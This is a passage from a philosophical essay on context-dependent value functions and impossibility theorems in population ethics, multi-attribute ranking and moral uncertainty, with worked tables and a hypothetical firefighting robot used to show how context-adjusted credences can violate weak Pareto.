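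The same is true when people use this method to escape an impossibility theorem. In the orchard case, we could use an attribute that has level 1 if Gain, Equality or Promise favours the option in the current comparison, and 0 otherwise. If Ana and Ben compare the options two at a time, this function meets all three conditions. But we could meet absurd conditions just as easily this way, so meeting these three gives us no reason to think that the original principles are compatible.

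Dietrich and List answer that we have to list, at least provisionally, the properties that could plausibly make an option right or good before we ask whether a theory has a representation. We might allow only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. They also require that the same properties count in any two contexts that do not differ in any listed property. With these restrictions, a theory can lack a representation, as the rules of politeness do when the list contains only sizes. But most of the moral judgment then goes into choosing the list, and the theorem does not determine what should be on it.

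Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, makes a related criticism of the version of the framework that explains people's preferences. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A function based only on cup colour predicts the same choice. Schwarz argues that Dietrich and List give no informative account of why taste rather than colour is the relevant property. We could define the relevant properties as the person's reasons, but then we could not use them to explain what reasons are.

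Schwarz also points out that we don't need a changing list of properties to explain why choices depend on the available options. The cake example supports him, because the property "largest on offer" can count in every choice with the same weight.

Dietrich and List could reply that they only want to represent moral theories, and that each theory has its own account of what matters. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it doesn't help a designer whose principles conflict, because the designer needs to know which attributes should count and the framework takes that as given.

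### Restrictions that would give the method content

One way to restrict the method is to state the norms before looking at the choices. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) respond to Sen by defining rational choice as conditional on external norms. In the cake example, we could use the norm "do not take the largest slice" to remove an option from each plate, then check whether a fixed ranking explains the choices among the rest. This leaves the medium and small slices on the full plate and only the small slice on the smaller plate. A ranking in which all the slices tie explains the choices.

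This approach cannot explain every set of verdicts, which is a point in its favour. Suppose a guest considers only the medium slice permissible on the full plate, but only the small slice permissible on a plate that also has an extra-large one. After the norm removes the largest slice from each plate, the first verdict requires the medium slice to rank above the small one, and the second requires the reverse, so no fixed ranking can explain both under this norm. The guest would have to name another norm or admit that one of the verdicts was a mistake.

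In any value function, the description of an attribute should not mention particular options or contexts, or say which option is permissible. "Largest on offer" passes this test, but "the medium slice on this plate" does not. Any change in weights should also follow a general rule. For example, a rule that parents give their own child double weight applies to every parent, including those whose decisions nobody considered when writing it.

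We should also separate changes in what matters from changes in the facts. Schwarz observes that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, though what you care about is staying dry. When the rain stops, the umbrella no longer helps, but staying dry matters as much as before. A designer who gives umbrellas more weight in wet weather has confused the two, and the function will overvalue an umbrella for someone who has a raincoat. Many apparent cases of context-dependent weights may be like this, and a fixed value function with better attributes can handle them.

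When context does change what matters, we need a reason for the change that would make sense to someone who had never heard of the impossibility theorems. Taking the largest slice is greedy because it leaves less for other people. If that is the reason, the attribute should stop counting when everyone else has finished eating and the host is about to throw the rest away. We can use such a reason to work out when context should make a difference, then test it against cases that were not used in the design.

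Attempts to resolve the mere addition paradox by letting a population's value depend on which others are available must also explain why the presence of a third population should change how the other two compare. Even a well-motivated explanation may conflict with dominance in its usual sense, because an option can be better on every attribute in one context and still receive a lower value there than another option receives elsewhere.

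## Letting betterness depend on the available options

In the mere addition paradox, A+ seems better than A, Z seems better than A+, and A seems better than Z. No transitive ranking can include all three judgements. But if the goodness of a population depends on what we compare it with, each judgement might be correct in its own context. Johann Frick's "Context-Dependent Betterness and the Mere Addition Paradox", a chapter in *Ethics and Existence*, takes its title from this idea.

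### Temkin's essentially comparative view

The philosopher Larry Temkin has developed this idea since 1987. His *Reply to Persson* (2014) contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on features of that outcome and can be represented by a number or range of numbers. Betterness is then transitive, and a third outcome cannot affect how two others compare. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in assessing an outcome can vary with the alternatives, so betterness may not be transitive.

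Temkin supports the Essentially Comparative View with examples in which people seem to apply different principles to different pairs. One example starts with a very long life that contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating pain. In the second life, the pain is slightly milder but lasts four years. In the third, it is milder still but lasts eight, and so on. The last life has sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. Most people think each life is better than the next, because a slight reduction in pain does not make up for doubling its length. They also think the last life is better than the first, because no number of mosquito bites could be as bad as two years of agony. Temkin explains these judgments by claiming that we add up pain when we compare neighbouring lives, but not when we compare the first and last.

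This approach to the mere addition paradox relies on the claim that inequality can count against A+ when it is compared with Z but not when it is compared with A. A+ is less equal than A only because it contains extra people, whose lives are worth living and whose existence harms nobody. But those people would be better off in Z.

Temkin also classes a narrow person-affecting view, which considers how particular people fare, as essentially comparative. A simple rule of this kind adds up the welfare of only those people who exist in both populations. If the ten people in A also exist in A+ and Z, the rule agrees with all three judgements:

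| Comparison | People who count | Their total welfare | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | the ten | 1,000 and 1,010 | A+ |
| A+ and Z | all 1,000 | 2,000 and 3,000 | Z |
| Z and A | the ten | 30 and 1,000 | A |

All three judgements hold whatever other options are available, and betterness is cyclic. But the rule has serious faults. It implies that adding a thousand tortured people to A would not make A worse, because they exist in only one of the two populations. And if Z contained none of the people in A, the rule would rank A and Z as equally good.

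According to a review of Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good*, he thinks we have to give up either transitivity or some other principle that now seems obvious, such as the principle that quality sometimes trumps quantity. He does not say that we should give up transitivity.

### A separate ranking for each set of options

A less radical approach keeps the ranking transitive within each set of available options but lets it change from set to set. For example, we can define a person's shortfall as how far their welfare falls below the highest level they could have under any available option. People who do not exist have no shortfall. We can then rank populations by total shortfall, with the smallest first.

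| Available options | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in A+ | Shortfall in Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 10 | 0 | | A+, A |
| A+ and Z | | 1,980 | 980 | Z, A+ |
| A and Z | 0 | | 970 | A, Z |
| All three | 10 | 1,980 | 980 | A, Z, A+ |

When only two populations are available, this rule gives the original judgement about them. When all three are available, it gives all the original judgements except that A+ is better than A.

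We can explain this change without mentioning the paradox. If Z is unavailable, the 990 extra people in A+ have the best lives they could have. If Z is available, choosing A+ leaves each of them at level 1 when they could have had 3. Similarly, the reason not to take the largest slice of cake is that it leaves less for other people.

However, the explanation seems to be about how we should treat people rather than how good their lives are. The people in A+ have the same lives whether or not Z is available. A critic can accept that the availability of Z makes it wrong to choose A+ but deny that it makes A+ a worse population. The rule also has a problem when the options contain different people. It counts a population of ten people at 100 and a population of ten other people at 3 as equally good, because nobody in either population could have been better off.

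### Losing ground one step at a time

Rankings that change with the options can lead to a bad result over a series of choices. Suppose a committee is planning a settlement for people who do not exist yet, and the current plan is A. A member proposes A+, which is better than A, so the committee adopts it. Then someone proposes Z, which is better than A+, so the committee adopts Z. Finally, someone proposes going back to the original ten people, who would now have only 99 each because of the delay. This is still much better than Z, so the committee agrees.

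Under both the shared-people rule and the shortfall rule, each change looks like an improvement if the committee compares only the current plan and its proposed replacement. Yet the committee ends up with ten people at 99, which it would rank below the original plan of the same ten people at 100. If the same proposals repeat, and each return to the ten people leaves them another point lower, they will have only 4 each after 96 rounds.

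Economists call this kind of argument a money pump because, in the usual version, someone with cyclic preferences pays for each exchange and ends up with what they had at the start. Muñoz notes in *Sources of Transitivity* that Donald Davidson, John McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave an early example in 1955.

A defender can reply that the committee should look ahead. If it knows someone will propose Z, all three populations are available from the start. The shortfall rule ranks A first in that set, so the committee should keep A. This is a good reply for someone who ranks each set of options separately, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the cycle, because on that view each of the three populations is worse than one of the others.

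Looking ahead also doesn't help if nobody expects Z, because the committee will adopt A+ and then move to Z when it becomes available. The defender could add that past options still count. The committee would still make the first three changes, but it would refuse to move from ten people at 99 back to A+. With Z still counted, the shortfall is 1,980 in A+ and only 20 for the ten people. The losses therefore stop after one round.

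The drawback is that the committee's choice now depends on its history. Another committee that has only ever had these two options should move from the ten people at 99 to A+, because nobody in A+ could then have been better off. The first committee should refuse A+, even though it faces the same choice with the same information about each option. With a fixed, transitive ranking, a committee needs neither foresight nor memory to prevent the loss. If every change is an improvement, the final plan is better than the original, even if the committee didn't foresee any of the proposals.

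Some critics of transitivity might ask which of two outcomes we have more reason to hope for, instead of which is better. But if these comparisons are also cyclic and guide the committee's choices, they will lead to the same losses.

### Arrhenius's theorem with a weaker ordering

The Arrhenius theorem that leads to the Repugnant, Sadistic or Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion needs a complete ordering and a scale that measures the size of gains and losses. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) proves a result that needs neither. It assumes the ranking is transitive but allows some populations to be incomparable. For welfare, it requires only information about which lives are good or bad and how some of them compare.

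Two of its five conditions are Egalitarian Dominance and Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. The other three are:

- Quality Addition: there is some group of excellent lives such that adding it to any population is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living.
- Non-Sadism: adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding any number of lives not worth living.
- Minimal Inequality Aversion: if a population has one group of equally well-off people and another group at a lower level, moving everyone to a level in between is at least as good, provided that enough people gain.

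The proof of the contradiction starts with 1,500 people at level 2. By Minimal Inequality Aversion, this population can be at least as good as 15 people at 100 and 1,485 at 1. By Non-Sadism, that population is at least as good as 15 people at 100 and one at −1. If five excellent lives are enough to make up for one slightly bad life, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority implies that this last population is at least as good as ten people at 100 and six at 3. By Quality Addition, adding the ten excellent lives to the six people at 3 can be at least as good as adding another 1,494 people at 3. By transitivity, 1,500 people at 2 are then at least as good as 1,500 at 3, which contradicts Egalitarian Dominance.

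This argument still applies if each set of options is ranked separately, because the context need not change from one comparison to the next. The proof uses only five populations, which could all be available at once. Any transitive ranking of those five violates at least one of the conditions.

A more promising reply is to reject Non-Sadism. Critics of the Mere Addition Principle think that adding many drab lives can make an excellent population much worse. They can doubt Non-Sadism for the same reason they doubt Weak Non-Sadism in Arrhenius's sixth theorem.

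### The Additive Impossibility Result

The Additive Impossibility Result avoids this doubt and makes weaker assumptions about the ranking. The comparison between two populations can depend on which others are available, and the ranking need only be acyclic, not transitive.

The theorem uses a relation called "sequentially worse". One population is sequentially worse than another if a finite series of populations leads from the first to the second, and each population in the series is worse than the next in every set of options that contains both. Because each step holds whatever else is available, the proof still works when the options change from one step to the next. Acyclicity then means that no population is sequentially worse than itself.

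The theorem also assumes finite fine-grainedness, so that a finite number of small steps connects any two welfare levels. It keeps two conditions from Arrhenius's sixth theorem, General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism (here called General Non-Elitism), under which enough gains to other people make up for one person's small fall. The result must now be sequentially better, not just at least as good. The two new conditions are:

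- Additive Anti-Repugnance: there are some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives for which the following holds, whoever else exists. Adding the terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living is sequentially worse than adding the excellent lives.
- Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism: some number of terrible lives, with nobody else in existence, is sequentially worse than any population in which everyone has a life worth living.

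The Mere Addition Principle is not one of the theorem's conditions. Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism compares two whole populations, so someone can accept it and still think that adding drab lives to an excellent population is very bad.

For a version of the proof with numbers, suppose ten lives at 100 are enough excellent lives for Additive Anti-Repugnance, and ten lives at −101 are enough terrible ones. Suppose also that the larger numbers in this table are big enough for the trade-offs to work:

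| | Population | Why it is better than the one above |
|---|---|---|
| P | a trillion at 2, another 1,000,010 at 2 | |
| Q | a trillion at 3, the other 1,000,010 at −101 | A trillion small gains outweigh about a million large losses |
| R | a million at −101, ten new people at 100 | Additive Anti-Repugnance |
| S | the same 1,000,010 people as in R, all at −100 | A million small gains to people who are worse off outweigh ten large losses |

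The move from P to Q takes two stages. In the first, 1,000,010 people fall to −101 while enough others rise to excellent lives. General Non-Extreme Priority, applied repeatedly, supports this stage. In the second, the people with excellent lives fall to 3 while everyone still at 2 rises to 3, which General Non-Elitism supports. In the move from Q to R, a million of the people at −101 stay there, while ten excellent lives replace the drab lives and the other ten terrible ones. General Non-Elitism also supports the move from R to S.

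But everyone in S has a terrible life, and everyone in P has a life worth living. By Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism, S is sequentially worse than P. The series therefore starts and ends with P, so P is sequentially worse than itself.

A total value function avoids the contradiction by violating Additive Anti-Repugnance, since it ranks Q far above R. A critical-level formula violates Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism, because enough lives below the critical level score lower than any fixed number of terrible lives.

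If a population like P is better than some group of excellent lives, and Q is better than P, then by transitivity Q is also better than those excellent lives. Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but rejects the Very Repugnant Conclusion should therefore doubt the trade-offs that lead from P to Q.

### Which condition the defender has to reject

The answer depends on how betterness varies with the options. Someone who thinks each comparison depends only on the two populations involved can accept every step and reject acyclicity, but then has to answer the argument about the committee.

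Someone who allows no cycles within any set of options has already accepted acyclicity in the theorem's sense, because a set containing every population in a cycle would contain the cycle too. They therefore have to reject one of the other conditions. Those who want to avoid even the additive version of the Repugnant Conclusion will probably reject General Non-Elitism or General Non-Extreme Priority. They can say that the condition they reject holds when only two populations are available but fails in some larger sets.

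This is a smaller concession than rejecting the condition altogether, but it is still hard to justify. Under General Non-Elitism, a small loss to one person is acceptable if enough worse-off people gain. The same people exist in both outcomes, and everyone else has the same welfare. It is difficult to see why the availability of some other population should make the exchange bad.

The shortfall rule gives up a different condition. When P, Q, R and S are all available, their total shortfalls are:

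| Population | Total shortfall |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Q | 103,001,030 |
| R | 103,000,000 |
| S | 102,002,000 |

The rule therefore ranks S first, although everyone in it has a terrible life, and P last, although everyone in it has a life worth living. Each of the trillion people at level 2 in P could have had 3, so each adds one point to P's shortfall. They do not exist in S, so they add nothing to its shortfall. Giving larger shortfalls more weight would not solve the problem, because we could make the group at level 2 even larger.

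If only P and S are available, the rule ranks P first. Making Q and R available as well reverses this ranking, although P and S are unchanged. The rule can avoid the mere addition paradox only by accepting a worse verdict than the ones it was meant to avoid. Other rules that depend on the available options may do better, but they also have to reject one of the theorem's conditions.

### Muñoz's rival diagnosis

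Muñoz argues that even if values never change with context, the way we combine several dimensions of value can produce cycles.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson had already suggested that Temkin's pain examples could violate transitivity on an Internal Aspects View. Temkin replied that if each outcome has a fixed value, and X and Z have different values, then Y cannot have the same value as both. This reply works if being equally good means having the same value. But Muñoz points out that a value could be a list of numbers instead of a single number. Transitivity then depends on the rule for comparing the lists.

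The cycle among the three school policies is an example. Each policy's ranking for welfare, equality and liberty stayed the same in every comparison, and majority rule produced the cycle. Muñoz does not recommend majority rule for values, because it would let a tiny advantage on two dimensions outweigh a huge disadvantage on a third.

He finds a more plausible rule in one of Temkin's own examples. Temkin could do without a fireplace, buy one for $800 that provided moderate comfort, or buy one for $1,100 that provided more. The extra comfort seemed worth another $300, and the cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Suppose that the cheaper option is better when the prices differ by more than $1,000, and that otherwise the more comfortable option is better. This rule produces the cycle, although the prices and levels of comfort never change.

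Muñoz treats a series of 100 populations in the same way. The first has 10¹¹ people at level 100. Each population after that is ten times larger and one point worse off, so the last has 10¹¹⁰ people at level 1. If the average levels of two populations differ by at least 99 points, the one with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is better. Under this rule, each population is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last. The rule is precise, and the cycle does not depend on many small steps, since the last population is better than the fiftieth, the fiftieth is better than the first, and the first is better than the last.

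However, a rule based on averages and totals cannot reproduce the judgements in the mere addition paradox. The average is 100 in A, 2 in A+ and 3 in Z. If the gap between A and Z is large enough for the average to determine the ranking, so is the larger gap between A and A+, which makes A better than both.

Another of Muñoz's methods does work here. He represents each outcome by a list with one entry for each possible person, leaving a gap for anyone who does not exist in that outcome. When we compare two outcomes, we ignore anyone who has a gap in either list. The shared-people rule works this way. The ten people have entries of 100 in A, 101 in A+ and 3 in Z, while the other 990 have gaps in A, 1 in A+ and 3 in Z. These lists stay the same whichever outcomes we compare, yet the rule still produces the cycle.

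One could also say that the value of A+ changes, so that the lives of the 990 people count toward its value when we compare it with Z but not when we compare it with A. Muñoz prefers fixed lists because he thinks a theory should include one dimension for each genuine way an outcome can be good. A+ is good for the 990 people, even if this does not help it in the comparison with A. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, hold that two theories of value are equivalent if they agree on every comparison. If so, the two descriptions state the same theory.

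Which description is right makes no practical difference to someone designing a value function, because a committee that follows either one will make the same choices and suffer the same losses. But Muñoz's argument shows that keeping the attributes and their levels fixed does not guarantee transitivity. The designer also has to combine them into a transitive ranking, for example by reducing them to a single number.

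His diagnosis does not extend to the shortfall rule. The lists for A and A+ are the same whether or not Z is available, so a fixed method of comparing two lists must always rank them the same way. The shortfall rule reverses its ranking when Z becomes available, so its ranking does depend on context.

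## Theorems that limit context-dependent value functions

Context can affect a ranking even when the options stay the same. Suppose a statistician compares people's standards of living by their health and schooling. People in the north of her country care more about health, so she gives health a weight of 0.7 there and schooling 0.3. People in the south care more about schooling, so she reverses the weights there. This seems a reasonable use of the general formula for context-dependent value functions, because the weights follow a rule that applies to everyone.

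Two of the four lives in this table are in each region:

| Life | Region | Health | Schooling | Score with northern weights | Score with southern weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | north | 2 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| y | north | 1 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| z | south | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| w | south | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

By northern norms, x is better than y (1.70 against 1.30). By southern norms, w is better than z (1.60 against 1.40). But if the statistician puts these four scores in a single list, z ranks below x even though z has better health and more schooling, and w ranks above y even though w has less of both.

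She might try to correct the southern scores, since a point may not mean the same thing in both regions. The correction would have to raise z's score from 1.40 to above 1.70 to put z above x, and lower w's score from 1.60 to below 1.30 to put w below y. No correction can do both and still keep w ahead of z. If she insists that better health and more schooling always mean a higher standard of living, she gets a cycle: z is better than x, x better than y, y better than w, and w better than z.

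### The theorem on dominance and context

In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (2007), the economists Pattanaik and Xu identified this conflict in measures of living standards that respect differences between people's evaluations or between communities' norms. In *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008), they extended the result to rankings of any options with several attributes.

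They divide attributes into core attributes, such as health and schooling, and ancillary ones, such as the region where someone lives. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Weak dominance in core attributes: if one option has more of a certain core attribute than another and no less of the rest, it is at least as good, whatever the ancillary attributes are.
- Context-dependence: the ranking of some pair of options is the reverse of the ranking of another pair with the same core attributes.
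- Weak continuity: if one option is better than another, it is still better after some small reduction in one of its continuously varying core attributes, or after some small increase in one of the other option's.
- Transitivity.

No ranking meets all four conditions, even if it leaves some pairs unranked. If dominance makes the option with more of the attribute strictly better, the result still holds when acyclicity replaces transitivity.

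The proof starts with the two pairs that context-dependence provides. Suppose z has the same health and schooling as x, and w has the same as y, so that z starts at (2, 1) and w at (1, 2). In the north x is better than y, and in the south w is better than z. Now improve z slightly and make w slightly worse. By continuity, w is still better than z if the changes are small enough. In the example, w starts ahead by 1.70 to 1.30, so it remains better if each attribute changes by less than 0.2. After the changes, z is at least as good as x by dominance, and y is at least as good as w. The four lives then form a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

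The proof needs these small changes because dominance does not rank two lives with the same health and schooling. Someone could think that a life at (2, 1) is better in the north than in the south. But if the region has no value of its own and only affects the weights, lives at (2, 1) are equally good in both regions, as are lives at (1, 2). The contradiction then follows immediately, without assuming continuity.

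At least one core attribute must vary continuously, and more of it must be better throughout its range. We can include an undesirable attribute such as cost by reversing its scale. Pattanaik and Xu also cover attributes such as calorie intake, where more is better up to a point and worse beyond it, but that version of the theorem needs a stronger continuity condition.

### Refusing to compare across contexts

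The simplest solution is to compare only x with y and w with z. Each region then has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, and dominance holds within it. This may be enough for a value function used only to choose between options that share a context. For example, a northern clinic can choose between treatments without knowing how its patients' lives compare with lives in the south.

It is not enough for the statistician, who wants to know which region is worse off. She could not even say that a starving, illiterate southerner has a worse life than a healthy, educated northerner. She would have the same trouble measuring progress within one region if its norms changed over time.

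She could limit comparisons across regions to cases where one life is better by a wide margin on both attributes. But if health and schooling run from 0 to 10, a margin of 2 points still allows a cycle. A southerner at (9, 2) is better off than a northerner at (7, 0), who is better off than a northerner at (2.5, 10), who is better off than a southerner at (0.5, 8), who is better off than the first southerner. With these weights, she would need a margin of nearly 3 points to prevent every cycle.

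Some choices also involve options with different contexts. In an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a car buyer thinks comfort matters more in a Mercedes and style matters more in a Bentley. If x and y are Mercedes and z and w are Bentleys, with comfort and style in place of health and schooling, the buyer has the same cycle. All four cars could be in one showroom, so the buyer cannot avoid comparing them.

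### Adding context to the list of attributes

Another response is to deny that an option with more of every core attribute must be better. This is reasonable if the list of core attributes leaves out something that matters.

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) restate a result they first published in 2001. They prove that if a value function does not depend solely on people's welfare and is continuous in at least one good, it must sometimes rank one outcome above another in which everyone is better off.

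For example, suppose everyone has a welfare level of 5 under either of two policies, but one policy violates people's privacy, and the value function subtracts 1 for the violation. Giving everyone slightly more of some good under that policy might raise their welfare to 5.01, but the policy would still rank lower, even though everyone is better off under it. Pattanaik and Xu derive the result from a stronger form of context-dependence, in which one option is better than another with the same core attributes. They then don't need to assume transitivity, because dominance contradicts the ranking of a single pair.

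Someone who values privacy for its own sake can accept this verdict, just as a deontologist can refuse to violate a right for a tiny gain in welfare. Privacy then belongs on the list of core attributes, and neither policy is better on all of them. The disagreement with Kaplow and Shavell becomes whether anything except welfare matters, which the theorem does not settle. But privacy is now an ordinary attribute with a fixed weight, so the value function no longer needs to vary with context.

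We can treat the regions in the same way. The statistician's formula is equivalent to averaging a person's health and schooling, then adding 0.2 times their "fit", which is how far the attribute their region values more exceeds the other one. Life x has an average of 1.5 and a fit of 1, so it scores 1.7. Life z has an average of 1.6 and a fit of −1, so it scores 1.4. If we describe lives by their average and fit, z is not better than x on every attribute, so a complete, transitive and continuous ranking can put z below x.

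Fit might benefit people, because they may enjoy more respect where their neighbours value what they have. If so, the statistician could look for evidence of this benefit, and she might find that it is worth more or less than 0.2 a point. If fit has no effect on people's lives, she has no reason to think that z is worse off than x, and adding fit as an attribute does not correct her mistake.

Hare used the same kind of cycle to argue against the view that we must help a child nearby but need not help one far away. A blog post, *Dominance Arguments and Singer's Pond* (2014), describes the version in his book *The Limits of Kindness*. A child called Ned is in danger, either near you or far away. In the far case, he would have a happier life if you saved him and a worse death if you didn't. Helping requires the same sacrifice from you in both cases.

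| State | Why it is better than the next |
|---|---|
| Ned is far away and you save him | His life is happier |
| Ned is nearby and you save him | You should help a child nearby |
| Ned is nearby and you let him die | His death is less bad |
| Ned is far away and you let him die | Your own interests count for more when he is far away |

The last state is supposed to be better than the first, so the ranking is cyclic.

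According to the post, you might feel guilty about letting a nearby child die, and saving a distant one might put pressure on you to save many more. The states would then differ in their effects on you as well as on Ned. Hare replied that we could add other downsides to outweigh these psychological ones, without changing the judgement that you should save Ned when he is nearby. A commenter on the post suggested that we could judge suffering nearby to be worse. This would make nearness a core attribute, but the post's author doubted that most people would be willing to base their preferences on such an arbitrary feature. Nearness seems harder to defend than privacy, because being far away makes no difference to how bad Ned's death is for him.

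In *Must One Be an Ogre to Rationally Prefer Aiding the Nearby*, the economist Weymark (2013) argues that Hare's reasoning works only if the nearby child and the distant child are the same person. If the distant child is someone else, a happier life for her is not a better outcome for Ned. We could still rank the states by how well the child in need fares, whoever that is, but this assumes that it doesn't matter which child benefits. Weymark adds that even when there is only one child, the argument applies only in very special circumstances or if "distant" means distant in time. The objection limits Hare's conclusion about charity but does not affect the theorem, whose attributes need not refer to particular people.

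### Using context only to break ties

A ranking that gives up continuity can be transitive and respect dominance in every context. For example, the statistician could give health and schooling equal weights everywhere and let regional norms break ties. Lives at (2, 1) and (1, 2) both total 3, so the one with better health ranks higher in the north, and the one with more schooling ranks higher in the south. The totals for z, x, y and w are 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8, and northern norms break the tie between x and y. The ranking is z, x, y, w, with no cycle.

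But southern norms no longer affect the comparison between z and w. A change of 0.1 in each attribute was enough to override them, and any smaller change would have been too. The theorem's proof shows that this is true of every transitive ranking that respects dominance across contexts. If two contexts reverse the ranking of the same core attributes, improving the losing option and worsening the winning one even slightly must end the reversal, or the cycle returns. Context can therefore influence only very finely balanced cases, which is far less influence than someone who varies the weights intends.

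Pattanaik and Xu's example of a ranking that satisfies weak continuity gives core attributes lexical priority over ancillary ones. This appears to be a mistake. If context alone makes one option better than another, the slightest loss in one of the better option's core attributes reverses the ranking, which weak continuity forbids.

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem assumes continuity, which a critic might call a mere mathematical convenience. Woo (2018) agrees that the assumption is problematic and rebuilds the theorem on a weaker one, proximity preservation, because a careful evaluation should not magnify small errors. The tie-breaking rule can magnify them, since a tiny error in measuring someone's health can determine whether regional norms count at all.

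### Different credences for different actions

Varying the weights can also cause trouble within a single decision. *Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which ethical theory is correct. A common way to decide under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. We assign each theory a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, so that the credences add up to 1. Each theory gives each action a score for how choiceworthy it is. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total.

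Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025) proposes letting context adjust the credences. In their model, credences can also represent how many people in a society support each theory. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It has time for only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

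FROBO has too little time and computing power to predict reliably how long the blockade will last. This makes a utilitarian evaluation of the left room unreliable but does not affect a rule requiring FROBO to rescue anyone in immediate danger. Szabo and Modgil therefore give each pair of a theory and an action a number above 0 and no higher than 1, with lower numbers for less reliable evaluations. They multiply each credence by this number and then rescale the credences so that they add up to 1. Suppose the initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory, and the number is 0.1 for the utilitarian evaluation of the left room and 1 for every other pair. The credences then become about 0.13 and 0.87 for the left room and stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the right room.

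These adjustments can lead FROBO to choose an action that every theory ranks below the alternative. Suppose its two theories are act utilitarianism, which always calculates consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows a rule when one applies and calculates consequences otherwise. FROBO's rule about saving lives applies to the patient but not to the insulin, so the number is 1 for the two-level evaluation of the right room and 0.1 for the other three evaluations. The initial credences are again 0.6 and 0.4.

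| Theory | Score for left room | Credence for left room | Score for right room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories score the left room one point higher, yet FROBO chooses the right room. This violates the weak Pareto principle, applied to theories instead of people. If FROBO used the same credences for both rooms, the left room would score exactly one point higher overall, whatever those credences were.

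### Why the violation is general

Szabo and Modgil prove that any method with the following two properties violates weak Pareto:

- Inter-theoretic responsiveness: if some theory gives action a a higher score than some theory gives action b, there are credences for the two actions that make the method rank a above b. The two theories may be different.
- Context surjectivity: whatever the initial credences, some context can turn them into any other credences, chosen separately for each action.

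The proof uses two actions, a and b, where every theory scores b higher than a, but one theory scores a higher than another theory scores b. In FROBO's case, a is the right room and b is the left room. Both theories score the left room higher, but two-level utilitarianism gives the right room 3 and act utilitarianism gives the left room only 1. Responsiveness implies that some credences make the method rank the right room above the left, and surjectivity implies that some context produces those credences. In that context, the method reverses every theory's ranking of the two rooms.

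Maximising expected choiceworthiness is responsive because we can put almost all the credence for each action on one theory. With a credence of 0.99 in two-level utilitarianism for the right room and 0.99 in act utilitarianism for the left, the right room scores 2.97 and the left 1.03.

Multiplying and rescaling is context-surjective because the multipliers can produce any ratio between credences. For example, to change credences of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.01 and 0.99, we can multiply the first by about 0.0067 and the second by 1, then rescale. Szabo and Modgil prove that a more cautious rule is also context-surjective. This rule replaces each credence with the smallest of the initial credence and the contextual numbers before rescaling.

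Surjectivity is a very strong assumption, since nobody would expect real circumstances to justify every possible set of credences. But a designer cannot rely on surjectivity being false to avoid the problem, because FROBO's limited computing power was enough to cause a violation.

### The likeness to Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison that holds within every group reverses after we combine the groups. Szabo and Modgil illustrate it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. On their account, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

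With invented figures, we can make the paradox match FROBO's decision exactly:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to get into | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0 of 130 (0%) |
| Easier to get into | 160 of 400 (40%) | 261 of 870 (30%) |
| Both | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 261 of 1,000 (26.1%) |

The departments correspond to the theories, and act utilitarianism is the department that is harder to get into. Women correspond to the left room and men to the right. The admission rates are the theories' scores divided by ten, and the shares of applicants are the credences. Men do better overall because most of them applied where admission was easier. Similarly, the right room has the higher overall score because most of its credence is in the theory that gives higher scores.

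Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation of weak Pareto is not a problem. They think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and they call for reassessing the criteria for judging aggregation methods, including weak Pareto.

The comparison with Simpson's paradox explains how the reversal happens but does not show that the right room is the better choice. The university's total admission rates are a misleading guide to whether it treats women unfairly, because men and women applied to different departments. Similarly, the totals for the two rooms may be misleading because they give the theories different weights.

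The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still scores the left room one point higher, but the totals are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so FROBO chooses the left. When the credences are the same for every action, such a shift changes every total equally and doesn't affect the choice. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore requires a meaningful zero for each theory, and these zeros must be comparable.

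Rescaling creates another difficulty when both theories' evaluations are equally unreliable, as they are for the left room. The credences return to 0.6 and 0.4, so the left room still scores 2.2, as it would if FROBO could predict the blockade perfectly.

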